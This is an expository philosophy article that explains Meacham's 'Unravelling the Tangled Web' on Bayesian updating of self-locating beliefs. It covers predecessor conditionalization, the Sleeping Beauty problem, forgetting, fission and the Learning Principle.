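# Meacham's "Unravelling the Tangled Web": Updating Beliefs About One's Own Place in the World

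## Beliefs about one's own place, and why the standard rule fails for them

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, such as "It is now noon" or "I am the patient in bed four". A full description of the world would not settle such a belief. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis illustrated this with two gods who share a world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) lays out the argument, the gods lack some knowledge, yet no fact about the world remains for them to learn, so they must lack knowledge of another kind. In John Perry's example from the same year, Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper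 with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he believed it of himself.

Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, has a standard rule for revising beliefs about the world as evidence comes in. The rule fails for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world. Christopher Meacham's "Unravelling the Tangled Web" (*Oxford Studies in Epistemology* 3, 2010, pp. 86–125) proposes a replacement. It first argues that the best-known test case, the Sleeping Beauty problem, mixes the question of self-locating belief with three others, which philosophers should settle before they judge the case.

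One issue is continuity, because any rule that ties later beliefs to earlier ones needs an account of which later believer continues which earlier one. Another is internalism, which concerns whether a rational norm may depend on facts the agent cannot access, such as an opinion she has forgotten. The last issue is merged believers. Someone who continues two earlier people has two sets of previous beliefs, but the standard rule allows for only one.

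### The standard rule and the clock

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard Bayesian rule for changing credences is conditionalization. On receiving evidence E, the agent's new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E:

new cr(A) = cr(A | E) = cr(A and E) / cr(E)

Someone about to see a die roll has credence 1/6 in a six. If she then learns that the number is even, which had credence 1/2, conditionalization raises her credence in a six to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3. It eliminates every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest, keeping their proportions. Eliminated possibilities never return, so once a credence reaches 1 or 0, conditionalization never changes it.

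That is harmless for a belief about the world, such as that the atomic number of lead is 82. To extend the rule to self-locating beliefs, Lewis proposed assigning credences to centred worlds instead of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be. A centred world is a possible world with a time and an individual in it marked, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Meacham calls centred worlds "alternatives" and beliefs about the world "de dicto" beliefs. The belief that it is 9 a.m. corresponds to the set of centred worlds whose marked time is 9 a.m. A belief about the world can also be represented as a set of centred worlds, by replacing each possible world with all the centred worlds inside it. But the belief that it is 9 a.m. can't be represented as a set of possible worlds, because it is true at some positions within a world and false at others.

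Even with this substitution, conditionalization cannot explain how an agent learns the time from an accurate clock, although Lewis thought the rest of decision theory could stay as it was. Suppose an agent is watching a clock that she knows to be accurate. At time t0 she is certain that it is t0, so her credence in "it is now t1" is 0. A moment later the clock shows t1. Her new evidence E entails that it is t1, so her old credence in E was also 0. The formula then divides 0 by 0, and conditionalization gives no answer. If her evidence were vaguer, so that E had some positive credence beforehand, the formula would be defined, but its numerator would still be 0 and her credence in "it is now t1" would stay at 0.

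Richard Jeffrey's generalization of the rule, which covers uncertain evidence, fails just as badly, as Namjoong Kim showed in 2009, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Meacham traces the trouble to the way conditionalization makes an agent's beliefs at different times conform to each other. Beliefs about what time it is should not conform, because the time has changed.

### Predecessor conditionalization

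Meacham's repair still demands agreement but changes what has to agree. It uses two terms, successor and predecessor, and treats time as a series of steps, one for each arrival of new evidence. The successor of a centred world (world w, time t, individual i) is the next stage of the believer at its centre. It has the form (w, t+1, j), where j is whichever individual counts as the continuation of i. The first centred world is then a predecessor of the second. In ordinary life, j is the same person a moment later, but the definition allows j to be someone other than i to leave room for cases where one person splits into two.

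Conditionalization rests on a simple thought: if my predecessor was certain that A was true, I should be too. With "it is t0" in place of A, that is false. A close neighbour of the thought survives, however. If my predecessor was certain that A would be true *for the successor*, then I, being the successor, should be certain of A. Evidence gets the same treatment, and the result is the rule that Meacham calls predecessor conditionalization:

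new cr(A) = cr(A will hold for my successor | E will hold for my successor)

In *Belief update*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the same procedure as two operations. The agent first moves her credence in each centred world to that world's successor, then conditionalizes on the new evidence in the usual way.

At t0, the clock-watcher has positive credence that her successor will see the clock show t1 (E). Anyone who sees an accurate clock show t1 is at t1, so if E will hold for her successor, "it is t1" will too. Her credence that "it is t1" will hold, given that E will hold, is therefore cr(E will hold) divided by itself, which is 1. When the clock changes, she becomes certain that it is t1.

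Now suppose she glances at the clock at t0 and looks away. She knows exactly what evidence she will get next but not when, and her credence that she will get it at t1 is 1/2. She does get it at t1. Since she was sure she would get this evidence, conditioning on it changes nothing, and her credence that it is now t1 equals her earlier credence that her successor would be at t1, which was 1/2. The rule therefore gives her the uncertainty she should have after losing track of the time.

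A third example in the paper shows that a belief can change even when the agent learns nothing new about its subject. At t0 the agent thinks that Mount St Helens will erupt either at t0 or at t1, and gives each 1/2. Her credence that the volcano *has erupted* is therefore 1/2. When she sees the clock reach t1, this credence rises to 1, because her earlier credence that the volcano would have erupted by her successor's time, t1, was 1/2 + 1/2. Her credences about when the volcano erupts, which are beliefs about the world, have not changed.

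It matters that the believer's earlier stage determines the shift. On a rival approach, the later stage shifts her old credences by the amount of time she senses has passed. In Schwarz's counterexample, a patient about to enter a medically induced coma is 90% confident that it will last a week and 10% confident that it will last a day. She also knows that, however long it lasts, she will wake feeling as if only a day or two has passed. Going by that feeling alone, she would be 90% confident that one day had passed and 1% confident that a week had. If she shifts her old credences by these figures and conditions on having just woken, the week gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and the day gets 0.1 × 0.9, so she ends up about 91% confident that she slept for a day. This is absurd, because she knew beforehand that the feeling would be misleading. Under predecessor conditionalization, she stays 90% confident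 that she slept for a week.

A more systematic argument for predecessor conditionalization builds on a 2006 proof by Greaves and Wallace. They showed that, under the usual idealizations, an agent who wants her future credences to be as accurate as possible, judged by her present credences, should plan to conditionalize. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, makes one change to their set-up, so that the accuracy of the later credences depends on how things stand at the later time. The best plan is then predecessor conditionalization, so long as each state has exactly one successor and no two states share one. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, adds that an agent escapes diachronic Dutch books (series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss) if and only if she follows this rule. Meacham and Schwarz have each published the rule, but Schwarz doubts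 that they have convinced anyone that it is the correct norm.

The restriction to one successor matters because, if a person will split into two, the formula can assign credence 1 to being each of them. Meacham must then choose between a local and a global rule for rescaling the results.

### Sequential rules and fixed-prior rules

Conditionalization and predecessor conditionalization are both sequential rules, which compute present credences from the previous credences and the new evidence. Many philosophers prefer a rule that starts instead from a fixed prior (on one reading, the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence at all). Her credences at any moment are that prior conditioned on all the evidence she has then. This rule can handle the passage of time, because the prior gives some credence to its being t0 and some to its being t1, and conditioning on her current evidence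 gives her present credence in each. It can also handle forgetting, because a possibility she had ruled out regains credence once she loses the evidence against it.

The bare fixed-prior rule does not guarantee that beliefs stay stable as time passes. *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs* (Meacham 2008) gives the example of a subject who watches an accurate clock and cannot tell whether she lives in world A or world B. At 9:00 she gives each a credence of 1/2. At 9:01 two new centred worlds replace the old ones, and the rule does not require their priors to be equal just because the 9:00 priors were. She could become nearly certain of A merely because a minute had passed. Meacham's remedy at the time was a different fixed-prior rule, which first sets the credence in each possible world and then divides it among the centred worlds inside.

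In 2010 Meacham studied sequential rules for convenience, not to refute fixed-prior rules. In the footnote explaining this choice, Meacham adds that the same three issues arise for both kinds of rule: a fixed prior has to belong to one continuing believer, it may well be inaccessible to her, and two believers with different priors might merge. Sequential rules do directly constrain how beliefs at one moment relate to beliefs at the next, whereas a fixed prior does so only as a side effect. In a later survey, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham judges one version of the fixed-prior approach especially promising. By contrast, Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent whose evidence deteriorates should keep the beliefs that her earlier, better evidence supported.

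### Sleeping Beauty and its three answers

The disagreement is sharpest in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought into the philosophical literature in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they erase her memory of the Monday waking. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

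Beauty has three possibilities to consider: Monday-heads, Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails. Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails are two positions within one possible world.

| Answer | Monday-heads | Monday-tails | Tuesday-tails | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer (Meacham in 2008) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

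Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should give Monday and Tuesday equal credence, because the two situations feel exactly alike and belong to the same world. Her credences in Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails should therefore be equal before she learns this too. Next, the researchers have to wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the coin afterwards without changing the problem. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because a fair coin would be about to be tossed. Her credences in Monday-heads and Monday-tails should therefore also be equal. All three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

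Elga's answer has the strange consequence that Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn nothing new about the world and forget nothing in the meantime. Elga accepts this. When Beauty wakes, which day it is becomes relevant to how the coin landed, and Elga thinks that such a change in relevance can rationally change a credence.

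Lewis disagreed in a 2001 reply. He argued that Beauty gets no new evidence that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails positions get 1/4 each. But Lewis also held that if someone then tells her it is Monday, she should conditionalize in the ordinary way. This rules out Tuesday-tails and raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even if the researchers have yet to toss the fair coin.

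Double halfers reject that last step. They reason that learning that it is Monday rules out a centred world but no possible world, so it is not evidence about the coin. Credence in heads stays at 1/2, and the credence in Tuesday-tails moves to Monday-tails. Meacham defended this answer in 2008. The even split between the two tails positions assumes that their priors are equal.

In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) reports that most published positions are thirder and gives a new argument against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream each morning, however the coin lands. While dreaming she has no evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2, but she must divide that half between Monday and Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. Ordinary conditionalization then lowers her credence in heads below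 1/2, and to exactly 1/3 if she had given each of the four combinations of day and coin result 1/4. Lewisian halfers accept conditionalization on evidence of this sort, so they can avoid this result only by insisting that the case with dreams is a different problem. Double halfers can reject the conditionalizing step.

Double halfers have a difficulty of their own. Michael Titelbaum imagined a second toss on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty, and asked what her credence should be, on waking, that *today's* toss lands heads. The double halfer's figures give 1/2 for its being Monday with Monday's toss landing heads, plus half of the 1/4 for its being Tuesday with Monday's toss having landed tails, which comes to 5/8. The thirder's figures give 1/3 + 1/6, the expected 1/2. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that double halfers must let the known chance of a fair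 coin fix Beauty's credence about Monday's toss while refusing to let it fix her credence about today's.

Predecessor conditionalization, applied without modification to Beauty's Sunday credences, yields none of these three answers. Whichever way the coin lands, her successor on Sunday night is someone waking on Monday. Her credences should therefore be 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and she should wake up certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this position steadfast halfing. If the coin lands tails, she will also wake on Tuesday in the same state of mind, wrongly certain that it is Monday. She also cannot apply the rule, because for all she can tell, her previous credences were those of Sunday night or those of a Monday night she has forgotten.

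## Continuity, internalism and merged believers

Like Beauty, someone who knows the day and the hour can be unable to tell what her previous credences were, simply because she has forgotten them. Meacham therefore sets self-locating belief aside and works out how conditionalization should handle continuity, forgetting and fusion, one at a time, before returning to Beauty.

### Who continues whom

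The relation that ties a later believer to an earlier one only has to pick out the earlier believer whose opinions should constrain the later one's, so it need not be personal identity as metaphysicians understand it. Meacham leans towards two accounts but commits to neither. One uses personal identity. The other counts a stage as the successor of an earlier stage if its mental state is the "natural psychological progression" of the earlier one. To work through examples, Meacham follows personal identity by default, except that after fission each resulting person is a successor of the original, and after fusion the merged person is a successor of both originals.

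The two accounts agree about ordinary days but not about Beauty's Tuesday waking. On the default account, that waking continues Monday night. If continuity is psychological progression, the waking continues Sunday night, because she wakes with Sunday's memories and none of Monday's. Monday and Tuesday also seem the same to her, so her state of mind on either morning leads as naturally to her state of mind on Monday night as to the one on Tuesday night. Her Monday-night self therefore has two predecessors, her Monday-morning self and her Tuesday-morning self, even though Tuesday morning hasn't happened yet. Meacham notes that anyone who adopts the psychological account has to give up the assumption that a successor always comes just after its predecessor.

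### Shangri-La and forgotten credences

The best-known case of forgetting is one that Frank Arntzenius described in 2003. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one through the mountains and one by the sea, and the guardians toss a fair coin to decide which path a traveller takes. On heads she goes by the mountains and remembers the journey ever after. On tails she goes by the sea, but as she enters Shangri-La her memories of the sea vanish and false memories of a mountain journey take their place. Suppose the coin lands heads. Arntzenius argues as follows:

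1. Before she sets out, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because all she knows about the toss is that the coin is fair.
2. On the way she sees the mountains, so her credence in heads should rise to 1.
3. Once inside, she knows that she would have these memories however the coin had landed. The only relevant information she has left is that the coin is fair, so her credence should go back to 1/2.
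4. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it requires her to stay certain of heads.
5. Conditionalization is therefore wrong.

Meacham traces the argument's force to step 3, which assumes that her credence need not fit information she no longer has. An internalist will accept this, but someone who thinks conditionalization describes how a person's credences at different times should cohere has no reason to, because whether two sets of credences cohere doesn't depend on whether the person can remember the first. One can attack any norm that links credences at different times in the same way, by describing an agent whose earlier credences have left no trace she can access and objecting that the norm still requires her credences to fit them. So internalism conflicts with every such norm, not just with conditionalization.

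A Bayesian can reject the internalist intuition or replace conditionalization with a rule that uses only what the agent can access now. Meacham doesn't choose, but shows what the replacement could be:

new cr(A) = Σᵢ new cr(my previous credences were pᵢ) × pᵢ(A | E)

The agent takes each set of credences she might previously have had and works out what conditionalization would prescribe for someone who had them. She then averages the results, weighting each by her present credence that she had that set. If she knows what her previous credences were, the average has only one term, so the rule reduces to conditionalization.

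In Shangri-La she was previously either certain of heads or certain of tails, so the formula becomes:

new cr(heads) = new cr(I was certain of heads) × 1 + new cr(I was certain of tails) × 0

But she was certain of heads if and only if the coin landed heads. The formula therefore requires only that her credence in heads equal itself, and any value from 0 to 1 will do. The formula does constrain her other beliefs. Suppose that rumours on the mountain path would have left her 80% confident that there is a war at home, and rumours on the sea path only 30% confident. If her credence in heads is now x, her credence in the war must be 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x). To fix x she needs another principle, such as Lewis's Principal Principle, under which her credence in an event should match its known chance. That sets x at 1/2 and her credence in the war at 0.55.

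So Arntzenius's 1/2 comes from a principle about chance, and the replacement rule only permits it. Meacham admits that the rule is weak. It would let a believer suddenly switch from confidence in one thing to confidence in another, provided that her beliefs about her own past credences changed too. He thinks a rule that depends only on the present can't be any stronger.

### Two believers with one successor

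When two people merge into one, Meacham proposes, the merged believer's credence should lie somewhere between those that conditionalization prescribes for her predecessors. If it prescribes 1/3 for one and 1/2 for the other, she may adopt any credence from 1/3 to 1/2. As a formula:

new cr(A) = Σᵢ αᵢ × crᵢ(A | E)

Here the crᵢ are the predecessors' credences, and the weights αᵢ are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. (The published formula has what looks like a misprint: it uses the subscript for the merged believer's own position instead of the predecessors', which would mean the weights made no difference.) Meacham leaves the weights open. A plain average would be harder to combine with the rule for forgetting, and it would conflict with a principle about learning that Meacham defends later in the paper. A believer with no predecessor, who has just come into existence, is under no constraint,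 because there are no earlier credences for hers to fit.

Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, objects that mixing can waste information. Suppose one predecessor has learned that A or B is true, and the other has learned that A is false. Together these facts entail B, so it seems the merged believer should conclude that B is true. But if both predecessors began by treating A and B as independent and giving each a credence of 1/2, the one who learned "A or B" now has a credence of 2/3 in B, and the one who learned "not A" still has 1/2. A mixture of these credences can't exceed 2/3, even though the combined evidence makes B certain. Meacham could reply that if the merged believer remembers both discoveries, they are part of her new evidence, and conditioning either predecessor's credences on them yields B. The objection still applies, however, when a discovery is reflected only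 in a predecessor's credences. Schwarz offers no alternative rule and sets fusion aside.

### What Beauty may believe

Together, the rules for forgetting and fusion require a believer's credences to be a mixture of what the updating rule prescribes for each predecessor she might have had. Combining them also raises a new question about someone who is unsure whether she had any predecessor. She could ignore the possibility that she has only just come into existence, since she would be breaking no rule if it were true. Meacham prefers to let her give that possibility any credence consistent with the rest, because her evidence may fit it just as well.

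Beauty has no such doubt. On the default account of continuity, her possible predecessors are herself on Sunday night and, after tails, herself on Monday night. For Sunday night's credences, the updating rule gives the steadfast halfer's 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in Monday-heads, Monday-tails and Tuesday-tails. On Monday night she would not have known what day it was, so as far as she could tell her next morning might have been Tuesday or Wednesday. The evidence she gets on waking rules out everything except Tuesday-tails, so for Monday night's credences the rule prescribes 0, 0 and 1. If w is her credence that it is now Monday, the mixture is:

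(w/2, w/2, 1 − w)

Her credences in Monday-heads and Monday-tails must therefore be equal, but w can take any value. If she also divides her credence evenly between the two tails wakings, as Elga requires, then w/2 = 1 − w, so w is 2/3 and each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. A credence of 1/2 in heads would require w = 1, or certainty that it is Monday. The rule thus excludes the waking credences that Lewis and the double halfers share, including Meacham's own answer of two years earlier. Schwarz describes a similar pattern. The shifted rule supports thirds if it is read as a norm about how present beliefs should fit present opinions about earlier ones, but taken literally, as a norm on change, it would make Beauty certain on each waking of what day it is.

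These results depend on the default account of continuity. If continuity is psychological progression, both tails wakings continue Sunday night. Beauty then knows what her previous credences were, so there is nothing to mix. But she has two successors if the coin lands tails, so the answer depends on how the updating rule handles fission. Lewis's figures become possible again. Meacham calls the thirder result "fragile" for this reason and leaves the choice of account open.

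### Dropping the norms that link different times

A more radical response is to give up norms of this kind. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), argues that what a person ought to believe now never depends directly on what she believed before, and that her beliefs about her own past opinions should carry no more weight than her beliefs about other people's. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from her present evidence, without settling that question. Under conditionalization, we would have to settle it, because the rule ties the copy's credences to the original's only if the two women are the same person.

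Hedden also rejects Meacham's suggestion that some looser kind of continuity could replace personal identity. Psychological continuity comes in degrees, and it is hard to see what formula would make earlier credences constrain later ones to a matching degree. It is also unclear why continuity should matter at all, since my being continuous with a certain earlier believer is usually no evidence about the question I am considering. On Hedden's view, someone who changes his favourite theory of physics several times a day without new evidence is still irrational, because his evidence supports the same opinion throughout the day, just as it would for two physicists who shared it. The traveller in Shangri-La needs no special rule for forgetting, because her credences at each moment should depend only on her evidence at that moment.

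*Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* (Builes 2020) argues that this view leads to double halfing. Builes measures the inaccuracy of Beauty's credence h in heads by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − h)² if the coin lands heads and h² if it lands tails. If she minimizes her expected total inaccuracy over all her wakings, tails counts twice and the best h is 1/3. If she minimizes the expected average, the best h is 1/2. Builes then changes the case so that the person who wakes on Tuesday after tails is a newly made duplicate. Only one waking is now Beauty's own, so the best h is 1/2 on either aim. The credence that minimizes one's own expected total inaccuracy therefore depends on who is identical to whom, which Hedden's view forbids. Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, the best h is again 1/2 on either aim.

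A thirder can resist in two ways. She could add up the inaccuracy of every matching waking, regardless of who has it. This method is just as impersonal and gives 1/3 in both cases. Builes can exclude it only by assuming that each stage of a person should care only about its own accuracy. The thirder could also object that the calculation weights heads by the coin's chance of 1/2, although the dispute is about whether Beauty should give heads that much weight once she is awake. If heads gets a weight of 1/3, the average inaccuracy is also lowest at a credence of 1/3. Builes accepts that double halfers must give heads more than 1/2 on today's toss, but considers this harmless on a merely self-locating question.

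### The duplicate brain

Schwarz defends norms that link different times with a case in which dropping them seems to have an implausible result. On Monday you are confident that you are not a brain in a vat, and you start to build an exact duplicate of your own brain in one. On Friday you switch it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If you and the duplicate have the same evidence, that evidence favours neither position, and your beliefs should depend only on your evidence, then you should now be about 50% confident that you are the brain in the vat.

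Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are not a duplicate. On Monday you already knew everything you would learn by Friday, and none of it seemed relevant then. If you do become unsure, you no longer know that you ever went to school, so your beliefs have become less accurate in a way you could foresee. You can also lose money predictably. On Monday you would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it back for $0.60. You could even get rid of an unwelcome belief, such as the fear that a lump in your neck is cancer, by having someone make a hundred duplicates of you with harmless lumps. You would then conclude that you were probably one of the duplicates.

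Hedden's side could answer that your evidence differs from the duplicate's, because only you have genuine memories of school, whereas the duplicate merely seems to remember it. Schwarz replies with a case in which a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, overnight tampering puts you in the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. By Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests. If only genuine memories count as evidence, your credence in blue should be near 1 if the treasure is in the blue chest. If it is in the red or the green chest, you have one genuine memory of an empty chest, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. Either way it has risen from 1/3, which you could have predicted at the start. Schwarz recommends staying at 1/3 for each chest, because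 the tampering ensures that your state on Wednesday does not depend on what you saw.

Internalists object that nobody can follow a rule about credences she has forgotten. Schwarz answers that such rules govern how a state of mind should develop and do not require the later person to look up her earlier opinions and revise them. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out, you should believe that one is left. That is right only if your earlier belief about the two apples should carry forward.

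The duplicate-brain case depends on an account of continuity. If the brain in the vat counts as your successor, you have undergone fission and have good reason to be unsure which one you are. Schwarz acknowledges this, and suggests building the duplicate by randomly altering copies of someone else's brain until one happens to match yours. That makes it less plausible that the duplicate is your successor, but it still is if continuity depends only on the natural progression of mental states. So someone who holds this view of continuity can accept norms across time and still reject Schwarz's verdict.

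### Updating under the threat of forgetting

Schwarz argues that Sleeping Beauty should not strictly follow norms across time, because she knows that she may be unable to follow them on Monday night. Strictly followed, they appear to demand the steadfast halfer's certainty that it is Monday. Beauty has to allow for memory loss even if the coin lands heads and nobody tampers with her memory. If the right norm could depend on the outcome of the toss, the most accurate policy after heads would be to wake up certain of heads, which is absurd.

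Schwarz introduces doxastic fission, in which whatever belief state someone chooses now will occur at several later points. All those occurrences should count equally when she judges how accurate the state will be. If Beauty knew that the coin had landed tails, certainty that it was Monday would be exactly right once and badly wrong once, so an even split between the days would be better. In the real case, heads and tails each have a chance of 1/2, but heads leads to one waking and tails to two. If she averages accuracy over the two tails wakings, the heads waking gets a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4, and the most accurate credences on the usual measures equal those weights. If she adds the accuracy of the two tails wakings instead, the most accurate credence in each of the three wakings is 1/3.

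Schwarz prefers averaging accuracy scores to adding them up. If the scores are positive, adding makes it better to split into many people with poor beliefs than to remain one person with excellent ones. If they are negative, it makes it better to remain one person with poor beliefs than to split into many with excellent ones. Thirders also face a sure loss. On Sunday Beauty would accept a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails, and on Monday, as a thirder, she would accept one that loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails, so she loses $1 either way. Schwarz concedes that halfers may be open to similar exploitation, and blames the memory loss, which keeps Beauty from following the ideal rule.

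Lewis's waking credences, which Meacham's rule for forgetting excludes, are thus the best ones. Meacham and Schwarz start from the same updating rule, but Meacham's Beauty applies it when she wakes, asking which credences she might have had before, whereas Schwarz's applies it on Sunday, asking which credences would serve her best across the wakings to come. Schwarz also accepts Lewis's awkward consequence that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

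Yet Schwarz agrees with thirders about the evidence. The description of the experiment supports the four combinations of day and coin result equally, and being awake rules out Tuesday-heads, so each of the other three has probability 1/3. Hedden holds that rational belief depends only on present evidence. Schwarz thinks thirders would be right if that were so, whereas Builes derives double halfing from the same view. Schwarz suspects that much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions, some asking what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes and others how her Sunday beliefs should change.

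## Fission and the Learning Principle

If both tails wakings continue Sunday night, Beauty has two successors at once, and predecessor conditionalization breaks down in such cases. Suppose a woman knows exactly who and when she is, and knows that in a moment she will split into two people, First and Second, in indistinguishable rooms. Afterwards each of them knows only "I am First or Second". The rule sets each one's credence in being First equal to the woman's earlier credence that First would be her successor, which was 1. It likewise sets each one's credence in being Second to 1. Nobody can be both, so the two credences should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.

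### Two ways to rescale

The excess arises because each successor inherits all of the woman's credence. Meacham considers two ways of scaling the credences down. The local rule scales those in the positions within each possible world so that they add up to the credence she already had in that world. The global rule scales the credences in every position in every world by one common factor so that they add up to 1. Under either rule, she then discards the positions that her new evidence excludes and scales up the rest.

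Meacham compares the local and global rules in a fission version of Sleeping Beauty. Someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If it lands heads, nothing happens to you. If it lands tails, you split into two people, neither of whom can tell their situation from the one you would have been in after heads. Before any scaling, the heads position and the two tails positions all inherit 1/2. The local rule leaves heads at 1/2 and halves each tails position to 1/4. The global rule multiplies all three by 2/3, which gives 1/3 each.

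Suppose also that after heads you will be in room 1, and after tails one of the two people will be in room 1 and the other in room 2. You then learn that you are in room 1, which rules out being the person in room 2 after tails. Under the local rule, your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. Under the global rule, it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Lewis and Elga, respectively, gave 2/3 and 1/2 for the original Beauty once she learns that it is Monday.

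The local rule shifts confidence towards the outcome with fewer people in it, as doomsday arguments do. Schwarz, whose own rule yields the same 2/3, illustrates how odd this is with a case in which a traveller's successor arrives on the nearer of two moons and will toss a fair coin to decide whether a second copy appears on the farther one. Before the toss, he should be 2/3 confident that the coin will land heads.

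### The Learning Principle

Meacham favours the local rule because the global rule lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 at the moment of the split, even though the scientists could have told you beforehand exactly what you would experience. It is hard to see how evidence you knew you would get could justify changing your mind about the coin.

The Learning Principle generalizes this complaint. It requires that your present credence in any claim about the world lie within the range of credences the updating rule might prescribe next. For example, if your credence that a die landed on six is 1/6 and you are about to learn whether the number is even, your credence will move to either 1/3 or 0, and 1/6 lies between them. Under the global rule, your credence in heads after the split can only be 1/3, so your present credence of 1/2 lies outside the range.

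The principle needs a special provision for death. Suppose an executioner will kill you if and only if the coin lands tails. All your successors will be certain of heads, so your present credence of 1/2 would again fall outside the range of theirs. Meacham therefore adds a stand-in for each successor who never comes to exist, and makes the stand-in certain of the world in which you died. The range then runs from 0 to 1, which includes 1/2.

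The principle resembles Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which requires someone who knows what her future credence will be to have that credence now. But Reflection is often wrong. If you have just played a game of cards, you should be confident of the result even though you know you will have forgotten it in ten years. Reflection constrains your credences at a single time by what you expect to believe later, whereas the Learning Principle constrains rules by what they prescribe for the next stage, whenever that stage comes. If you are about to forget how a coin landed, the Learning Principle requires only that the rule prescribe certainty for your successor. An internalist who finds that requirement unreasonable will already have replaced the rule with one that averages over possible past credences.

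The principle also explains why Meacham did not want merged believers to take a plain average of their credences. If two people with credences of 1/3 and 1/2 were about to merge, a rule that required 5/12 would violate the principle for both of them, but a rule that permitted any credence from 1/3 to 1/2 would not.

Self-locating beliefs are exempt. The clock-watcher is certain that it is t0 and knows that in a moment she will be certain that it isn't, and nobody should object to that. Meacham justifies the exemption on the grounds that your successor must be in the same world as you, but can exist at a different time and might even be a different individual. Only facts about the world are therefore guaranteed to stay the same from one stage to the next.

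### The black and white room

The local rule and the one Meacham defended in 2008 give different results in a second case. If a fair coin lands heads, you do not split, and a second fair coin determines whether you go into a black room or a white one. If the first coin lands tails, you split, and one successor goes into each room. You then open your eyes and see the colour of the walls.

The 2008 rule works from fixed priors and takes three steps, as Meacham set it out:

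1. Discard every position that your present evidence excludes.
2. Rescale the possible worlds that still contain at least one position, keeping the proportions between their priors.
3. Divide each world's credence among its remaining positions in proportion to their priors.

The prior is 1/4 for heads with a black room, 1/4 for heads with a white room, and 1/2 for tails. Seeing black walls rules out heads with a white room. Tails keeps its full 1/2, because that world still contains someone looking at black walls, so your credence in heads falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. Seeing white walls has the same effect. The global rule also gives 1/3, since each successor gets the prior of its world, which is 1/2 for each tails successor and 1/4 for each heads successor. Under the local rule, each of the four positions has credence 1/4 before you look. Either colour eliminates one heads position and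 one tails position, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

| Credence in heads | Local rule | Global rule | Meacham's 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the toss, before any further evidence | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| On learning "room 1" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On seeing black walls | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On seeing white walls | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Meacham knew about this result in 2008, in a version with Monday and Tuesday wakings, and tried to limit the sceptical worry it raises. Suppose that in some strange worlds scientists are making brains in vats, one for each experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience will eliminate most of the ordinary worlds and none of the strange ones. If you begin 1% confident of the strange worlds, and spread the other 99% evenly over 99 possible experiences, then any experience will raise your credence in the strange worlds to 1/2.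 Meacham replied that only someone who considers a peculiar set of possibilities would face this problem. The strange worlds most people consider don't include every experience they might have, so experience eliminates many of those worlds too. Two years later Meacham treated the black and white room as a reason to want a different rule.

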